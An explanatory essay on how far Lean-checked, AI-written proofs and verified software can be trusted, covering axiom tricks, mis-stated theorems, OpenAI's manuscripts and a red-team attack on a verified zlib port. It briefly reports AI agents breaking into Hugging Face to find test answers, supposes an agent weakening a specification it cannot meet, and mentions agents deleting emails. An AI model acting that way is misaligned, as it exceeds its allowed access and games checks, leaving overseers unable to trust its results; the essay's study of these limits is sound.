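Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before trusting a theorem because Lean checked it. Two are whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and whether the code compiles. According to Xataka, the other two are whether the code proves exactly that formal statement and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

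Only the first question requires mathematical judgement, but the others can take work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI had written the 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unfamiliar code can delete files when it runs. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

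A dishonest proof might also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could "prove" any theorem by adding an axiom that assumes it. Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator as the "gold standard" against malicious proofs. The user supplies a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms. According to the tool's documentation, a successful run guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. This guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and the sandbox is secure.

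The kernel has had bugs, including one that made it possible to prove false statements. Programmers have therefore written several versions in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, who confirmed one another's mistake, these independently written versions provide a useful check on one another.

The Riemann proof passed all of these tests. Dozens of people compiled it, and a separate reconstruction at MIT produced an identical file. Every kernel accepted it, one of them in 28 minutes. The formal statement was a single line already in mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, so Alpöge had not written it.

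### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, about 42 percent of the main results have a formal proof.

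OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof containing this step.

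Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The company had warned that results without a Lean check might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the checked papers first. Readers could then have relied on those papers immediately and treated the rest as drafts.

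The presence of Lean code does not show that a paper's main theorem has been checked, though. OpenAI published code for 290 theorems, and for about 38 of these (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive result, but not the conjecture. This is not a failure of Lean, and OpenAI never claimed that all the code covered the main theorems, but careless readers could be misled.

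People have to read the unchecked papers themselves, which is difficult. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the paper on a favourite problem. The quality of the writing matters much more when readers have to find the errors themselves than when a kernel has already accepted the proof.

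### A result used without reading the proof

On 24 November OpenAI added a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, this one with a Lean certificate. The conjecture is about polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner takes at least three edges. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and 6 − 3 = 3. Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges to get from any corner to any other.

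Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but his shape needed only about 5 percent more edges than Hirsch's formula allows. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial, a formula built from powers such as n² or n³, always allows enough edges. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial does.

This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. If even the shortest route can be extremely long, every version of the method that stays on exact corners will be slow on some problems.

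Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because of the Lean certificate. She could still use the theorem. She and her colleagues had already shown that the method runs in polynomial time if the software slightly alters the numbers in the constraints. Combined with the disproof, this means the alteration provably makes the method faster. She expects little direct effect on practical software, partly because the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

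She needed to know exactly what the theorem claimed, but not why it was true. Relying on a theorem this way is safe only if someone has compared the Lean statement with the conjecture.

### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a plausible but faulty version in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
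```

The first symbol means "for all", the arrow means "implies", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well formed. People would notice the mistake when nobody could prove the statement, and the author could correct it by requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero.

A mistake in the other direction is harder to catch. Suppose the author adds this condition but accidentally types "less than zero". No natural number is less than zero, so the statement would apply to no numbers and be automatically true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The kernel would have checked the proof correctly, but the author would have proved nothing about Fermat's equation.

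A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either mistake in a statement this short, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry when Buzzard wrote, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions that matter in that proof take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

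In his view, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that the AI managed to prove it. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, since a careless error in the definitions would probably make the statement false, like the first version of Fermat. A proof is weaker evidence against an error that makes the statement too easy to prove.

Mathlib reduces how much people need to read, because human experts check its definitions. It contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. If a definition is used in many theorems, any error in it has also had many chances to show up. Authors could test a new definition by proving a few familiar facts about it, for example that a newly defined group has the number of elements that textbooks give.

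### The medallists' objection

Mathematicians usually want a proof to give them understanding as well as confidence that a theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A proof that nobody reads can settle the problem without starting this process.

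Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's output in much the same way.

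An earlier project suggests that formal checking can help with this. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who later signed the medallists' declaration, asked Lean's users to check a theorem he still had doubts about. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle". But the people in that project worked through the proof themselves, and nobody gets that experience when an AI writes millions of lines in a few days.

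People who do not read a proof can miss valuable results in it. On 24 November OpenAI also published a long paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a second major result in one of the paper's intermediate steps. It concerns how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list, and researchers had made almost no progress on this kind of question since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. The Lean code covered part of the matrix result but not this step.

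The medallists are right that checking a proof in Lean does not replace reading it if the aim is to learn something. Their objection applies less to someone like Huiberts, who needed to know whether the conjecture was true and already understood what would follow from it.

### Checking software against a specification

Programmers can use the same division of labour. A person reads a specification, which sets out what a program must do, and a machine checks a proof that the code does it.

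Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, so that for the input 3, 1, 2, the only acceptable output is 1, 2, 3. A person can read both requirements in a minute, and they stay the same whether the code is ten lines long or ten thousand.

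*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's creator, describes a much larger example from early 2026. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the library's tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody tries. The AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input.

kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break the result. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, which was looking for bugs, would not give up on discovering that the code was verified. Claude ran the software on a huge number of unusual inputs, about 106 million runs in one night, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

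It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to the account that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. One came from a missing specification and allowed a denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program unusable. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, the underlying software that Lean programs need to run. The proofs had assumed this software was correct.

The first bug resembles a faulty formalisation. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. A program could satisfy this and still use up all the computer's memory on a file that an attacker designed for that purpose. To prevent this, a person has to think of the danger and add a memory limit to the specification.

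Even so, two bugs after such an extensive search is a very good result, and the experimenter could use the proofs to work out where to look for the remaining risk. In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit that develops Lean announced a more ambitious project. De Moura reported that month that they plan to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the code that implements it, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people.

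For a programmer with a coding agent, this could replace some of the tedious review of individual commands and changes. The programmer would study the specification once, and the agent could then rewrite the code any number of times, provided that each version came with a proof that it met the specification. But someone would have to reread the specification whenever the agent changed it, because an agent that could not meet a requirement might weaken it.

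### Tasks without a complete specification

The traveller who sends an agent to book a train could specify part of her task precisely. A simple program could check that the ticket costs at most £80 and is for a train that arrives by noon on the right Saturday. But it would also accept a train that leaves at four in the morning, which she would refuse. She could add a rule about departure times, but she may not know all her requirements until she sees a ticket that breaks one.

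Other tasks cannot be formally specified. Nobody has formally defined a good job candidate or a tactful email, and a recruiter who tried would probably leave out much of what matters. A machine can check some necessary conditions, such as whether a candidate has the required licence, but people have to judge the rest.

Checking also works best when people can hold back the result until the check is finished. A proof can stay on a server until the kernel accepts it, and a company can refuse to install a program until its proof is complete. But when an agent deletes emails, the damage is done before anyone checks the inbox.

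Checking a result also doesn't help people redirect work in progress. If an agent spends a week on a hopeless approach, the kernel can't reveal the problem, because there is no finished proof to check. People can divide a theorem into smaller statements and have Lean check each one, which gives them places to step in. When the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem in September 2025, people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck, and they could do so only because they understood the mathematics. Someone who wanted to change the strategy halfway through a 17-million-line proof would struggle to follow the work so far, as would a reader of GPT-6 Astra's partly unreadable reasoning.

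People also cannot tell from a correct result what the agent did to obtain it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, and someone checking only their answers would have accepted any they copied correctly. People who rely on checked results therefore still have to limit what an agent can access while it works.
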